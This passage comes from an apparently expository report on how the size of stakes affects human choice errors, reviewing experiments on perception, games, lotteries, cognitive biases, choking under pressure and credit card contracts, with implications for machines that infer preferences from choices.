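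The logit formula uses only the gap in reward to represent both how much a choice matters and how hard it is to see which option is better. In ordinary life a large gap is often easy to see, but it may not be when someone is choosing between two long pension contracts. A learner that calibrated β on choices where large gaps were obvious would probably predict too few errors on the contracts.

### Valuable options and large gaps

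Choosing between $100 and $101 is no more important than choosing between $10 and $11, because only a dollar is at stake either way. Psychologists often compare "high-value" choices, between two things that people like a lot, with "low-value" choices, between two things they like less, but the high-value choices have higher stakes only if the gap between the options is larger. If the gap is the same, the logit model predicts equally many errors in both, while Luce's ratio rule predicts more in the high-value choices.

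Blair Shevlin, Ian Krajbich and colleagues tested this with foods, artworks and symbols whose values people had learned. The two options in a high-value pair differed in value by as much as the two in a low-value pair, according to Ohio State University's *People are fast and accurate when making high-value decisions*. *High-value decisions are fast and accurate, inconsistent with diminishing value sensitivity* reports that people mostly chose faster and more accurately between the high-value options. People also became more cautious when the researchers warned them that a high-value choice was coming.

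Two critics, Pirrone and Tsetsos, suggested that people were trying harder rather than getting better at telling the values apart, and that the design may have prompted the extra effort. In *Reply to Pirrone and Tsetsos*, Shevlin, Smith and colleagues (2022) agreed that valuing the options and deciding between them are distinct processes, but defended their evidence for sharper discrimination. If the critics are right, people respond to how important a choice feels, even when they have no more to lose from a mistake.

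The finding on accuracy has not held up well across other experiments. Pirrone, Sala and Evans (2025), in *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy*, reanalysed 40 datasets and controlled for the difference in value between the options. People were generally faster when both options were valuable, but on average they were no more or less accurate. The largest positive effect, in one of Shevlin's own experiments, would raise accuracy from 80% to about 83% when the total value of the options rose by one standard deviation within the experiment. In another experiment by the same group, which used numbers, accuracy tended to fall as total value rose.

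When people had to pick the brighter of two lights, they made more mistakes if both lights were bright. That would be typical of perception, where a fixed difference is harder to notice between two intense stimuli. If people perceived value in the same way, they should also have made more mistakes when both options were valuable, but Pirrone and colleagues found no sign of this for foods, numbers or learned symbols. This evidence is imperfect because some of the experiments did not control for how difficulty changed with total value. Still, it gives some support to the logit model's assumption that errors depend only on the difference in value between the options, even though errors fall much more slowly as pay rises than the model predicts.

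### One choice in a game

Mistakes are harder to identify in games than in perception tasks because the best choice usually depends on what other people do. Dominated options are an exception, because they do worse than some other option whatever the opponent chooses. *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour* (Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves, 2020) used two games with such options. In the simpler one, a player's percentage chance of winning a prize was as follows:

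| Player's choice | Opponent chooses 1 | Opponent chooses 2 | Opponent chooses 3 | Opponent chooses 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

Option 4 is always worse than option 3, and option 3 is always worse than option 2, so a player who wants to win should not choose 3 or 4. If both players reason this way, only options 1 and 2 are left, and option 1 is better. The harder game replaces both 80s with 10s. Only option 4 can then be ruled out at first, and reaching option 1 takes three rounds of elimination instead of two.

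The prize was $22 for some participants and $2.50 for others, and anyone who didn't win it got $2. The amount at stake was therefore $20 or 50 cents, a fortyfold difference. In the simpler game, choosing option 3 instead of option 2 lowered the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, a loss worth at least $2 with the large prize and 5 cents with the small one. The researchers recruited 1,714 participants online in 2020 and 2026. Each participant played one game once for money, after two unpaid practice rounds without feedback.

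If everyone's prize rises together, a player may choose differently just because they expect a more careful opponent. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves avoided this by varying a player's own prize separately from the opponent's, and found that the player's own prize mattered much more. When it was larger, dominated choices fell from about 27% to 15% in the simpler game and from about 11% to 6% in the harder game, and participants took over 40% longer to decide.

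We can calculate a stakes exponent for the simpler game by treating options 1 and 2 as correct and options 3 and 4 as errors. A random player would then be right half the time, as in the two-option formula. When the stakes rose by a factor of 40, the log-odds of a correct choice rose from 0.98 to 1.72, a factor of 1.76. The exponent is ln(1.76)/ln(40), or about 0.15.

This calculation assumes that an error reduced the chance of winning by the same amount for both prizes. That is only roughly true, because participants playing for the larger prize also expected their opponents to play better. It also assumes that $20 is worth 40 times as much as 50 cents, which is reasonable for such small sums, and that dominated choices were mistakes rather than favours to another player. Finally, it treats the participants as a single typical person. If some of them clicked at random, the exponent for the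 rest would be somewhat higher.

In the harder game, a random player would choose the dominated option only a quarter of the time. Subtracting a random player's log-odds, ln 3, again gives an exponent of about 0.15. The agreement is probably partly luck, but it suggests that the lower error rate in this game doesn't reflect a different response to stakes.

If β per dollar were fixed, players would have made almost no dominated choices at the larger prize. Fitting the choices in the simpler game requires β per dollar to fall to about 1/23 of its value at the smaller prize. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves report that β was higher with the larger prize, which is consistent with this fall if β is measured in winning chances, since these look the same on the screen whatever the prize. In those units, β rises by a factor of 1.76.

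When the prize was larger, the share of participants choosing option 1 rose from 35% to 53% in the simpler game but stayed at about 15% in the harder one, where finding option 1 takes three steps of reasoning. However, option 1 was not the best choice in the harder game, given how other people actually played. Option 2 won more often, and the share of participants choosing it rose from 33% to 46% with the larger prize. Someone who recognised option 1 as the theoretical solution but expected opponents to miss it was right to choose option 2. A researcher who counted only option 1 as correct would therefore have missed a fairly large improvement.

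Many of the errors came from wrong beliefs about opponents. Participants forecast how likely each of their opponent's choices was, and they chose options that looked better by those forecasts more often than options that looked worse. This pattern did not hold when the researchers ranked the options by how well they would actually have done. The larger prize raised the share of participants who made the best choice given their own forecast from 40–50% to 60–70%. But participants underestimated how much better opponents with a large prize would play, so their forecasts of those opponents were less accurate. A learner that assumed people's beliefs were correct would mistake some of these errors for preferences.

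McKelvey and colleagues found little support for the logit model's predictions about payoff size in games without a dominated option. Each player had two choices, and an opponent could exploit a predictable player, so in equilibrium both players had to randomise. Raising all the payoffs by the same factor doesn't change the equilibrium, but under the logit model it should move actual play closer to equilibrium.

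In one game of this kind, Ann wins 9 if both players choose the first option and 1 if both choose the second, while Bob wins 1 if their choices differ. In equilibrium, Ann chooses the first option 50% of the time and Bob chooses it 10% of the time. With β = 1, the logit model predicts 89% for Ann and 31% for Bob. Quadrupling the payoffs changes the predictions to 74% and 13%, a difference that should be easy to detect. But if the stakes exponent is 0.15, quadrupling the payoffs has the same effect as raising β by only 23%, so Ann's percentage barely changes and Bob's falls from 31% to 27%. A small response to payoff size in such a game is therefore consistent with a low exponent and doesn't show that stakes have no effect.

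McKelvey and colleagues got a significantly better fit by letting players differ in how noisily they chose. Concern about such differences also led Dean and Neligh to check their results student by student.

The table lists the exponents from the experiments that report errors at different levels of pay. Each exponent compares the lowest and highest levels, except for dots and angles, where it compares the lowest and highest quarters of pay.

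| Task | Increase in stakes | Errors at low stakes | Errors at high stakes | Stakes exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured balls (Dean and Neligh) | 19 times | 33% | 25% | 0.16 |
| Coloured balls (Dasaratha and He) | 25 times | 37% | 31% | 0.13 |
| Polygons (Caplin and colleagues) | 32 times | 37% | 32% | 0.10 |
| Counting dots (Caplin and colleagues) | About 7 times | 52% | 29% | 0.3 |
| Judging angles (Caplin and colleagues) | About 7 times | 55% | 56% | 0 |
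| Simpler game (Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves) | 40 times | 27% | 15% | 0.15 |
| Harder game (Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves) | 40 times | 11% | 6% | 0.15 |

With an exponent of 0.15, the stakes have to rise about a hundredfold to double the log-odds of a correct choice. The highest pay in these experiments was modest, and people might respond more or less strongly when they can gain or lose a month's income. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves warn against extrapolating to extreme stakes.

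### Lotteries, where caution looks like error

When stakes rise in choices between lotteries, it is often hard to tell whether errors have changed at all. The best-known experiment on stakes in such choices is Charles Holt and Susan Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, from 2002. Subjects made ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of getting the higher amount rose in steps from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cares only about average winnings picks the safer lottery four times and then switches to the riskier one.

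Subjects made about five safe choices on average at these payoffs, and about seven when Holt and Laury multiplied the payoffs by 90. If every choice of the lottery with the lower average payoff counted as a mistake, the error rate would have risen from roughly 10% to 30%. Holt and Laury concluded instead that people become more averse to risk when more money is involved.

But part of the shift could come from people making fewer errors. A subject who chose at random would make five safe choices out of ten on average. Someone who prefers the safer lottery in seven of the ten choices but picks at random half the time will make six safe choices on average. If high stakes lead them to concentrate and stop picking at random, they will make seven, and they will look more cautious although their tastes haven't changed. The statistical model that Holt and Laury fitted used a single noise parameter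 for all levels of pay, so it would have attributed such a change to tastes.

Subjects in the original experiment had faced the low payoffs before the high ones. Glenn Harrison and colleagues argued in a 2005 comment that experience with the task could affect later choices, and their own experiment suggested that order explained part of the increase in caution. Holt and Laury replied with new data from subjects who each saw only one level of pay. Those offered higher real payoffs still made more safe choices.

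That answered the objection about order, but comparing two groups doesn't show whether they differ in caution, in noise or in both. Only the last of the ten choices, between a sure $3.85 and a sure $2.00, has an answer that doesn't depend on attitudes to risk. To separate caution from noise, an experimenter could include more such choices at each level of pay, or ask people the same question twice. Contradictory answers would be a sign of noise, because a stable dislike of risk doesn't make people contradict themselves.

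## Reasoning biases and performance under very high pay

Few of the experiments on perception and games offered anyone more than $40, so they leave open an objection that the economist Richard Thaler described in 1986. His colleagues dismissed laboratory evidence of irrationality by saying, "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right." Thaler thought data should settle the question. People can get a problem wrong because they don't try hard enough or because they don't know how to solve it, and a large bonus should help much more with the first than with the second.

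### A month's income for a right answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested the objection on 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where a research budget can pay for bonuses that are very large relative to local incomes. Each student first answered two questions with no bonus. They then answered two questions of a different kind, one of which was picked at random to earn a bonus of either $1.30 or $130 if answered correctly. The median student's income was about $120 a month.

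The researchers used four kinds of problem with known answers. One came from the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people check their first thought. A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The right answer is 5, but the answer that comes to mind is 10. If the ball cost 10, the bat would cost 110 and the total would be 120.

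A second kind of question tested whether people take account of how common something is to begin with. Suppose 1% of women screened have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but also comes back positive for 9.6% of healthy women. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer? Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive, but so do 95 of the 990 healthy women. The answer is 8 out of 103, or 7.8%. Most people guess far too high. Enke and colleagues also used a version that gave counts of women instead of percentages and added a diagram.

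In the card problem, every card has a number on one side and a colour on the other, and a friend claims that all the even-numbered cards are green on the back. The four cards on the table show 3, 8, green and brown. To test the claim, you have to turn over the 8 and the brown card, since only an even number with a colour other than green would disprove it. Many people turn over the green card, which can't disprove the claim. In an easier version with the same logic, people decide whom to check in a bar where drinkers of alcohol must be at least 18.

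The last kind of task tested anchoring, which is the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Students used their phone number and year of birth to calculate a number that came to about 20 or about 80. They then said whether a quantity, such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was more or less than that number, and gave their own estimate of the quantity.

The table shows the results for the problems with right and wrong answers. The fourth column gives the largest improvement compatible with the data at 95% confidence.

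| Problem | Correct at $1.30 | Change at $130, in percentage points | Largest plausible gain, in percentage points | Extra time taken at $130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 38% | +9.9 | 18 | 35% |
| Cancer-type problem, percentages | 11% | −2.7 | 4 | 47% |
| Cancer-type problem, counts | 25% | +7.5 | 18 | 52% |
| Cards, abstract | 19% | −4.8 | 3 | 30% |
| Cards, bar | 59% | +2.8 | 14 | 28% |

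The students tried harder for $130, spending an average of 72 seconds on each question, about 40% longer than at the lower pay. But they did significantly better only on the reflection test, and error rates at the higher pay still ranged from about 40% to 90%. Higher pay didn't weaken anchoring. Raising the anchor from 20 to 80 raised the average estimate by about 29 at the lower pay and 30 at the higher pay.

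On the two hardest problems, the data rule out all but a tiny benefit from paying 100 times as much. On the easier versions, a gain of 14 to 18 points is still possible. The comparison with unpaid answers is weaker evidence because the unpaid questions always came first, but it also suggests that pay makes little difference. Students took about as long when unpaid as when offered $1.30, and were only slightly less accurate.

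Disbelief in the offer probably doesn't explain the results, which are very similar when counting only the roughly two-thirds of students who later recalled the size of the bonus exactly. The students also weren't unusually bad at such problems. Without a bonus, they got 34% of the reflection questions right, compared with 36% in a collection of studies with almost 45,000 participants, mostly from the United States and Europe.

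Enke and colleagues also asked 68 people, 45 of them researchers and the rest Harvard students, to forecast the results. On average, the forecasters expected accuracy to rise by 25% from no pay to $1.30, and by another 25% from $1.30 to $130. They correctly predicted that errors would persist, but on every task they overestimated how much money would improve accuracy. Over the five tasks in the table, raising pay from $1.30 to $130 increased accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, from about 32%, and the rise may have been due to chance.

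The burden of extra effort doesn't seem to explain these results. Students who spent a minute longer on a question were about one percentage point more likely to get it right. If the extra minute caused that gain, it was worth about 65 cents to a student playing for $130, since only one of the two questions counted. That is $39 an hour, and these students lived on about $120 a month.

More likely, the students stopped because they thought they had finished. On a scale from 0 to 7, they rated their confidence at 6.2 on average for both the reflection test and the card problems, and the bonus hardly changed these ratings. Enke and colleagues suspect that most students didn't have the right way of looking at the problem, and that trying harder doesn't easily lead to it. This would also explain why the reflection test was the exception. Anyone who doubts that the ball costs 10 shillings can check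 by adding up the prices, but someone who thinks the woman's chance of cancer is 80% can't find the mistake without knowing how to combine the numbers.

Enke and colleagues take the results as evidence against theories in which biases are a sensible way to save effort, including one that predicts weaker anchoring at higher stakes. The results are still consistent with the more general theory of costly attention, which requires only that accuracy not fall as pay rises, because none of the falls in the table was statistically significant.

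### When the wrong answer is the popular one

In choices between two options, β = 0 means choosing at random, so someone who is wrong more than half the time, and not just through bad luck, can't have a positive β. A negative β would fit, but its predictions for higher stakes are absurd. Someone who is wrong 55% of the time at stakes of $1 would have a β of −0.2 per dollar, and at $100 they would practically always choose the worse option.

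The questions in Nairobi had more than two possible answers, so a high error rate is not enough to rule out a positive β. There are 16 ways to turn over some, all or none of four cards, and a student who did it at random would be right only 6% of the time. The 19% who solved the abstract version were well above that. But for any number of options, the logit model gives

P(right answer) / P(particular wrong answer) = exp(β × bonus),

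which is greater than 1 if β is positive. The right answer should therefore be more popular than any single wrong answer. On the reflection test it wasn't. Over all levels of pay, 39% of answers were right and about 50% were the tempting wrong one. Among the students who gave one of those two answers, 56% were wrong.

A machine that assumed a positive β and saw only these answers would conclude that the students preferred being wrong, and would become more certain of it with every new student. Assuming more noise would only slow this down. To get the right result, the machine would have to represent the students' false belief that the ball costs 10 shillings. On the percentage version of the cancer problem, 11% of students came within five points of the right answer, compared with about 10% expected from picking whole numbers from 0 to 100 at random. Judged by accuracy alone, β was close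 to zero. But the students' answers were mostly too high, and random guesses would not all have been too high for the same reason.

The stakes exponent isn't very useful for problems like these, because it assumes that people at least lean towards the right answer. Most students solved only one of the tasks, the bar version of the card problem. If we treat all 15 wrong combinations of cards as equally tempting, the exponent for that task is about 0.01, and the largest gain compatible with the data would raise it to only 0.04. Perception tasks and games mostly gave exponents of 0.10 to 0.16.

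Some biases are more basic than a faulty calculation. One is what psychologists call a Pavlovian bias, in which people and other animals tend to act when they might gain something and hold back when they might lose something, even if the opposite would serve them better. In *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases* (2024), Algermissen and den Ouden had 55 people learn by trial and error whether to press a button for each of several symbols. People could win points on some symbols and lose points on others, and for half of each kind the right response was to do nothing. On half the trials, a red circle signalled that five times as many points were at stake.

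People pressed the button more often for symbols that offered a gain, whether or not pressing was correct. Higher stakes made them slower, especially when the right response went against this bias, but no more accurate and no less biased. In the best-fitting drift-diffusion model, the slowing came from more time spent on things other than weighing the evidence, such as seeing the symbol and moving a finger, rather than from needing more evidence before responding.

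The experiment is weak evidence about stakes that people care much about, because participants earned course credit whatever they did and their points counted only towards a small extra reward of candy. But its results fit those from Nairobi, where students also took more time without doing much better.

### A pattern that grows with the stakes

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that many people answer inconsistently, at least according to the standard theory of risk. With the larger of two sets of prizes in a recent experiment, the choices are:

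- First pair: $80 for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of $80, a 10% chance of $400 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- Second pair: an 11% chance of $80, or a 10% chance of $400.

Many people take the sure $80 in the first pair and the chance of $400 in the second. This violates expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability. Whichever option you choose, you have an 89% chance of getting $80 in the first pair and an 89% chance of getting nothing in the second. Your choice matters only in the other 11% of cases, where both pairs offer $80 for certain or a 10-in-11 chance of $400. So if you prefer the $80 in one pair, you should prefer it in the other.

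Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, ran this experiment online with 955 students in Nairobi. Some chose between real prizes of 80 cents and $4, and others between real prizes 100 times larger, the biggest of which was worth four or five months' income. Each of these students made only one choice, so the researchers compared how many took the safer option in each pair. With small prizes, 15% took it in the first pair and 5% in the second, a gap of 10 percentage points. With large prizes, the figures were 56% and 32%, a gap of 24 points. Expected utility theory predicts no gap, so behaviour moved further from the theory as the stakes rose. (Other students, who only imagined the large prizes, answered fairly similarly.)

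Noise is a poor explanation for the increase. Under expected utility theory, the difference in value between the two options is the same in both pairs, so a logit chooser would take the safer option equally often in both, whatever their β. Stronger noise in one pair could create a gap, but Gneezy and colleagues point out that random errors push choices towards 50%. With large prizes, most people took the safer option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second, so errors would have made the gap look smaller.

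It is less clear that the pattern is an error. Allais thought people reasonably attach special value to certainty when a prize is large relative to their wealth, and he chose enormous prizes for his original example to make the point. Someone who would be miserable for years after turning down a certain $80 and getting nothing has a reason to take the $80. That reason doesn't apply in the second pair, where they would probably get nothing anyway. The opposing view is that the way the first pair is presented misleads people, and that they would change their minds if someone showed them that the two choices are the same. Letting people reconsider, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, would help distinguish these views, but Gneezy and colleagues didn't give their students that chance. They describe their experiment as one about preferences, with no objectively correct answer.

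The pattern can become more common as the prizes grow even if the feeling behind it gets no stronger. Suppose that people always give too much weight to the 1% chance of nothing. With small prizes, $4 is about five times as good as 80 cents, so the riskier option is far better in both pairs and the extra weight makes no difference. But $400 may be much less than five times as good as $80 to someone who earns about that much in a month. The options are then close in value, and a little extra weight on the 1% is enough to change the choice in the first pair. Gneezy and colleagues show that the leading alternatives to expected utility theory all allow the pattern to depend on the stakes in some way like this. A learner that recorded every departure from expected utility as an error would infer that students became less rational when offered more money, even though their tastes may not have changed.

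### Pay that makes performance worse

The best-known evidence that money can make people choke under pressure comes from *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2009). In the study, 87 residents of a rural Indian town played six games of skill, memory and problem-solving. The games included fitting nine metal quarter-circles into a frame, repeating a sequence of coloured lights, recalling the last three digits of a list, steering a ball through a maze and throwing balls at a target. A very good performance in a game earned 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on the player's group, and a good one earned half as much. The top prize was about four-fifths of what the average person in rural India spent in a month.

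Players at the two lower pay levels did about equally well, earning 35% and 37% of the maximum available to them, but those at the highest level earned only 20% of their maximum. The highest-paid players reached the "very good" standard in 6% of games, compared with 26% for the lowest-paid. In the packing game, a quarter of the lowest-paid players reached it and none of the highest-paid did.

Only about 30 people played at each level of pay, so the results for individual games are uncertain. In three of the six games, the highest-paid players earned a smaller share of the maximum than everyone else by a statistically significant margin. In the ball-throwing game, they earned a slightly larger share than the lowest-paid players.

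Ariely and colleagues then tested 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on two four-minute tasks, each paying a maximum of about $30 or $300. In the first, the students searched grids of 12 numbers for the two that added up to 10. In the second, they pressed two keys alternately as often as they could. Higher pay improved performance on the key-pressing task but worsened it on the number search.

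In a third experiment, 39 people at the University of Chicago solved an average of 1.16 out of three anagrams per minute when working privately and 0.67 when standing in front of the group. The pay was 33 cents per anagram in both cases, so this is evidence about the effect of an audience, not of money.

Later experiments with the number grids found weaker effects. Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz (2020), in *Does the size of rewards influence performance in cognitively demanding tasks?*, gave 149 people in Denmark ten minutes of number grids and ten minutes of anagrams. Half earned the equivalent of about €0.26 per solution and half earned €1.30. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many they solved or in how hard they said they had tried. The higher rate was good pay for students, but it was only five times the lower one, so the result doesn't rule out that very large sums harm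 performance.

In *The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses*, Macera (2025) tested 293 students in Chile with pay much closer to the original study's. They earned nothing for solving fewer than ten grids in four minutes, and either $13 or $133 for solving ten, with more for each further grid. Students who had answered a general advertisement solved about 6.2 grids at the lower pay and 0.36 fewer at the higher pay, a 6% drop that could easily be due to chance. Individual results varied a lot, and about 40% of these students did better at the higher pay.

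Macera also tested students who had answered an advertisement asking whether they were fast at adding up numbers, and others who could practise for up to 20 minutes first. These groups did 12% and 9% better at the higher pay. So, at least on this task, higher pay doesn't harm everyone's performance, and the harm isn't hard to prevent. The ten-grid threshold complicates the comparison, though, because only about one in seven students in the basic group reached it. Most of the group therefore earned nothing at either level of pay, and some may have given up.

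Several things could cause choking. People under pressure may start to think consciously about movements they normally make automatically. They may concentrate too narrowly to notice an unusual solution, or be distracted by thinking about the money. All of these affect how well people carry out an intention, so the resulting mistakes are different from choice errors. The villager who threw a ball and missed wanted to hit the target and had no better one to choose.

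This distinction matters for machines that learn from demonstrations. If a machine treats every demonstration as a choice, as Jeon and colleagues propose, a nervous demonstrator's clumsy movement would count as a poor choice, or as evidence that they wanted to move that way. Choking is probably a much smaller problem for a machine that learns from comparisons between two finished options, because pointing at the better one takes no skill. Searching for two numbers that add up to 10 lies somewhere in between, because a student who runs out of time has failed to find the answer but hasn't chosen a wrong one.

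There is less evidence that money makes people choose worse. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) describes one case, in which Hal Arkes and colleagues asked people to predict from students' grades which of them had won honours. They gave participants a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and warned them that it would be hard to beat. Unpaid participants mostly followed the formula and were right 66% of the time. Participants who earned 10 cents per trial more often abandoned it for their own judgement, and were right 63% of the time. The difference is small, but the extra effort did lead to worse choices.

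### Effort and know-how

Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much people earned for good performance. Most commonly, pay made no difference to average performance, though it often made responses less scattered. Introducing pay made a difference more often than raising existing pay did. They knew of no replicated experiment in which people violated a theory of rational choice at low stakes but obeyed it at high stakes.

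Their informal survey covered studies they happened to know of and those in four leading economics journals, and mostly counted how many found an effect. Pooling many small experiments that each find nothing can reveal a modest effect, so "no difference" in such a count may mean that the difference was too small to detect with 40 students. The Nairobi studies are more informative on this point because they are large enough to put a limit on how large an effect they could have missed.

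Pay helped most reliably with tasks that reward attention and persistence, such as clerical work and remembering lists. In one experiment, accountancy researchers showed people 28 checks that a company might use to prevent fraud and mistakes. People who earned money for each check they remembered recalled 12.0 on average, compared with 9.8 for those on a flat fee. When they only had to recognise the checks on a longer list, the averages were 16.3 and 15.8. People can recall more items by searching their memory for longer, but looking at an item for longer does little to help them recognise it. Similarly, pay helped more with counting dots than with judging angles.

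At the other extreme, some problems are so hard that effort has almost no effect. Camerer and Hogarth give the example of a puzzle in which people bid for a company whose owner knows more about its value than they do. Real money didn't improve the average bid, because very few people can work out the best one. Pay also has little effect when people are already doing well. In one task, participants repeated strings of four digits, sometimes adding one to each digit. Higher pay made their pupils widen, a sign of mental effort, but they were already getting 88% right and didn't improve.

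Sometimes pay changes what people do without making them any more capable. If a red light comes on 60% of the time and a green light 40%, at random, the best strategy is to bet on red every time. People usually bet on green now and then, but do so less when they earn more for a correct guess. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that they find the task boring and enjoy some variety, or like winning on the less likely color. If so, the bets on green were not errors. People gave up a little expected money for entertainment, and did so less often when it meant giving up more.

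To explain these differences, Camerer and Hogarth compare thinking to factory production, which needs both labour and capital. Labour is mental effort, which money can increase immediately. Capital is what a person already knows: facts, methods, rules of thumb and practice at similar problems. They estimate that one session of practice has about the same effect as at least tripling the pay. The comparison also helps explain Macera's results, because the students who had practised, or had volunteered because they were fast at adding, already had skills that made the extra effort useful.

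The evidence suggests that higher pay reduces errors caused by lack of effort but does little when people don't know how to solve the problem. It may also do little for people who wrongly believe they have already solved it, even when checking would be easy. These findings apply to what people can do in an hour or so at a desk, because the experiments gave nobody time to take a course or ask an expert. Outside the laboratory, someone with a month's income at stake can often do both, if they realise they need to.

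## Household financial choices

If people choose much better when the stakes are high and they have plenty of time, their credit card, insurance, mortgage and investment records should show it. These records are harder to interpret than experiments, though, because nobody assigned the stakes at random and researchers have to work out afterwards which option was right.

### A choice between two credit cards

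In late 1996, a large American bank began letting new credit card customers choose between a card with an annual fee and a card with no fee but a higher interest rate. In *Do Consumers Choose the Right Credit Contracts?*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015) followed more than 155,000 of these accounts from 1997 to 1999.

The right choice depended on how much the customer would borrow. For new customers, paying a $23 fee lowered the interest rate by 4.15 percentage points. The fee card was therefore cheaper for anyone whose average debt was above about $554, since 4.15% of $554 is $23. Someone who owed $3,000 saved about $100 a year by paying the fee.

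About 40% of customers ended up with the card that cost them more. Roughly three-quarters of them had paid the fee but borrowed too little to justify it, so they lost at most the fee. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the fee was cheap insurance for anyone who might need to borrow, so many of these customers may not have made a mistake.

Choosing the card without the fee and then borrowing heavily could be much more expensive. The table covers about 51,000 customers who never switched cards and who, judging by their later debt, should have paid the fee. The customer numbers and actual error rates come from the 2006 working-paper version of the study. The last two columns start from the actual error rate at $0–25 and show predicted rates for the other ranges, calculated at the midpoint of each range, or at $300 for the highest.

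| Yearly saving from paying the fee | Customers | Actual errors | Errors with a fixed β | Errors with a stakes exponent of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0–25 | 17,287 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| $25–50 | 10,192 | 30% | 17% | 29% |
| $50–100 | 12,016 | 25% | 4% | 22% |
| $100–200 | 8,908 | 17% | 0.2% | 14% |
| $200–300 | 2,047 | 10% | 0.003% | 9% |
| Over $300 | 472 | 6% | 0.0003% | 7% |

At stakes of about $12.50, the log-odds of having the right card were 0.52, which makes β about 0.042 per dollar. If β stayed the same, the log-odds at $300 would be 24 times as high, or 12.6, and three or four customers in a million would have the wrong card. In fact, 30 of the 472 customers in that group did. The group's log-odds were 2.7, only about five times as high as at $12.50, so the stakes exponent is ln(5.1)/ln(24), or about 0.5. That exponent also roughly predicts the error rates at stakes in between,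 which weren't used to calculate it.

Errors fell much faster here than in most of the perception tasks and games, where exponents were mostly between 0.10 and 0.16. One likely reason is that a large debt makes the right card easier to recognise as well as more important. Someone who owes $8,000 can see almost without arithmetic that a low interest rate is worth $23, but someone who owes $600 has to do the calculation.

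When more than $100 was at stake, the error rate was roughly inversely proportional to the amount, so the average loss per customer stayed at around $24 a year. A fixed tolerance for loss would produce this pattern, but people with that tolerance would guess when less than $48 was at stake, and these customers did better than guessing.

### Surprises, differences and missing customers

Some of these errors may have been bad luck. A customer who lost a job and had to borrow may have chosen sensibly given what they knew. If 6% of the heaviest borrowers had reasonably expected to pay their bills in full, the group with over $300 at stake might contain no choice errors. Small surprises matter more at low stakes, where a new customer who expected to owe $500 and ended up owing $800 counts as having made an error. Surprises could therefore make the exponent look too low or too high.

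Some evidence suggests that surprises were not the main cause. Debt on these cards was very stable from month to month, and error rates were similar in customers' first and second years. Surprises should also have mattered less to wealthy customers, who had at least $25,000 with the bank. Yet 10% of wealthy customers without the fee card carried an average debt of over $1,200, compared with 12% of all customers without it.

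Customers could also switch cards at any time, and the lower rate then applied to their existing debt. An unexpected need to borrow may explain the original choice, but it does little to explain keeping the wrong card for another year. Fewer than 1% of the customers without the fee card ever switched to it. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that an extra $100 a year in savings made this switch about a quarter more likely, raising the chance only from roughly 0.7% to 0.9%.

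The mix of customers changed with the stakes, which is a bigger problem for the exponent because it accounts for part of the apparent response to stakes. Among wealthy customers who should have paid the fee, 67% had the wrong card when less than $25 was at stake, and 56% did at $100–200. This group made up 16% of the customers at the lowest stakes and almost none at the highest. Without them, the error rate falls to 6% from 31% rather than 37% as stakes rise, and the exponent drops to 0.4.

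Differences between customers could also hide a strong response to stakes. Suppose every customer followed the standard formula exactly, with an exponent of 1, but β was 0.006 per dollar for 60% of them and 0.107 for the other 40%. The group's error rates would still come within about three percentage points of the actual ones at every level of stakes. Above $50, the customers with the higher β would make almost no errors, and the others would make nearly all of them. The study can't rule this out because it covers only one initial choice per account, so the exponent of 0.5 describes the population, and individuals may respond to stakes quite differently.

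A simpler mixture, in which some customers never looked at the terms and picked at random while everyone else shared one fixed β, doesn't fit the error rates. About 13% of customers would have to pick at random to produce the errors at the highest stakes. The model would then predict a 9% error rate at $50–100, where the actual rate was 25%.

Customers may also have leaned towards the fee card for reasons unrelated to their later debt, such as wanting insurance. A model with a constant lean and a fixed β of about 0.0066 per dollar fits the table almost as well as an exponent of 0.5. But it predicts that about 61% of the customers who would lose by paying the fee would still pay it, and only 46% did. Excluding wealthy customers narrows the gap to 66% predicted and 55% actual. A lean towards the fee card is probably only part of the explanation.

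The data leave out accounts that closed before December 1999. Some customers may have left because they noticed an expensive mistake, and some shrewd borrowers may have left for a better deal elsewhere, so the direction of the bias is unclear. As a check, Agarwal and colleagues looked at accounts opened in 1999, which had little time to close. The overall error rate was 35% for accounts opened in the first half of the year and 38% for those opened in the second, not far from the 40% for the whole sample. But the check doesn't cover error rates at each level of stakes.

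The stakes also depended partly on the choice itself, because people with the lower interest rate had a reason to do more of their borrowing on that card. This would have moved customers with the right card into the higher ranges, making errors appear to fall faster as the stakes rose than they really did.

These problems make the exponent uncertain, but they don't make it plausible that only a few customers in a million would make an error at $300. For that to be true, nearly all of the 30 customers who appeared to make one would need to have had some other reason for their choice. A new customer had $300 at stake only if they owed an average of about $7,800 over the whole study period.

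### Health plans and mortgages

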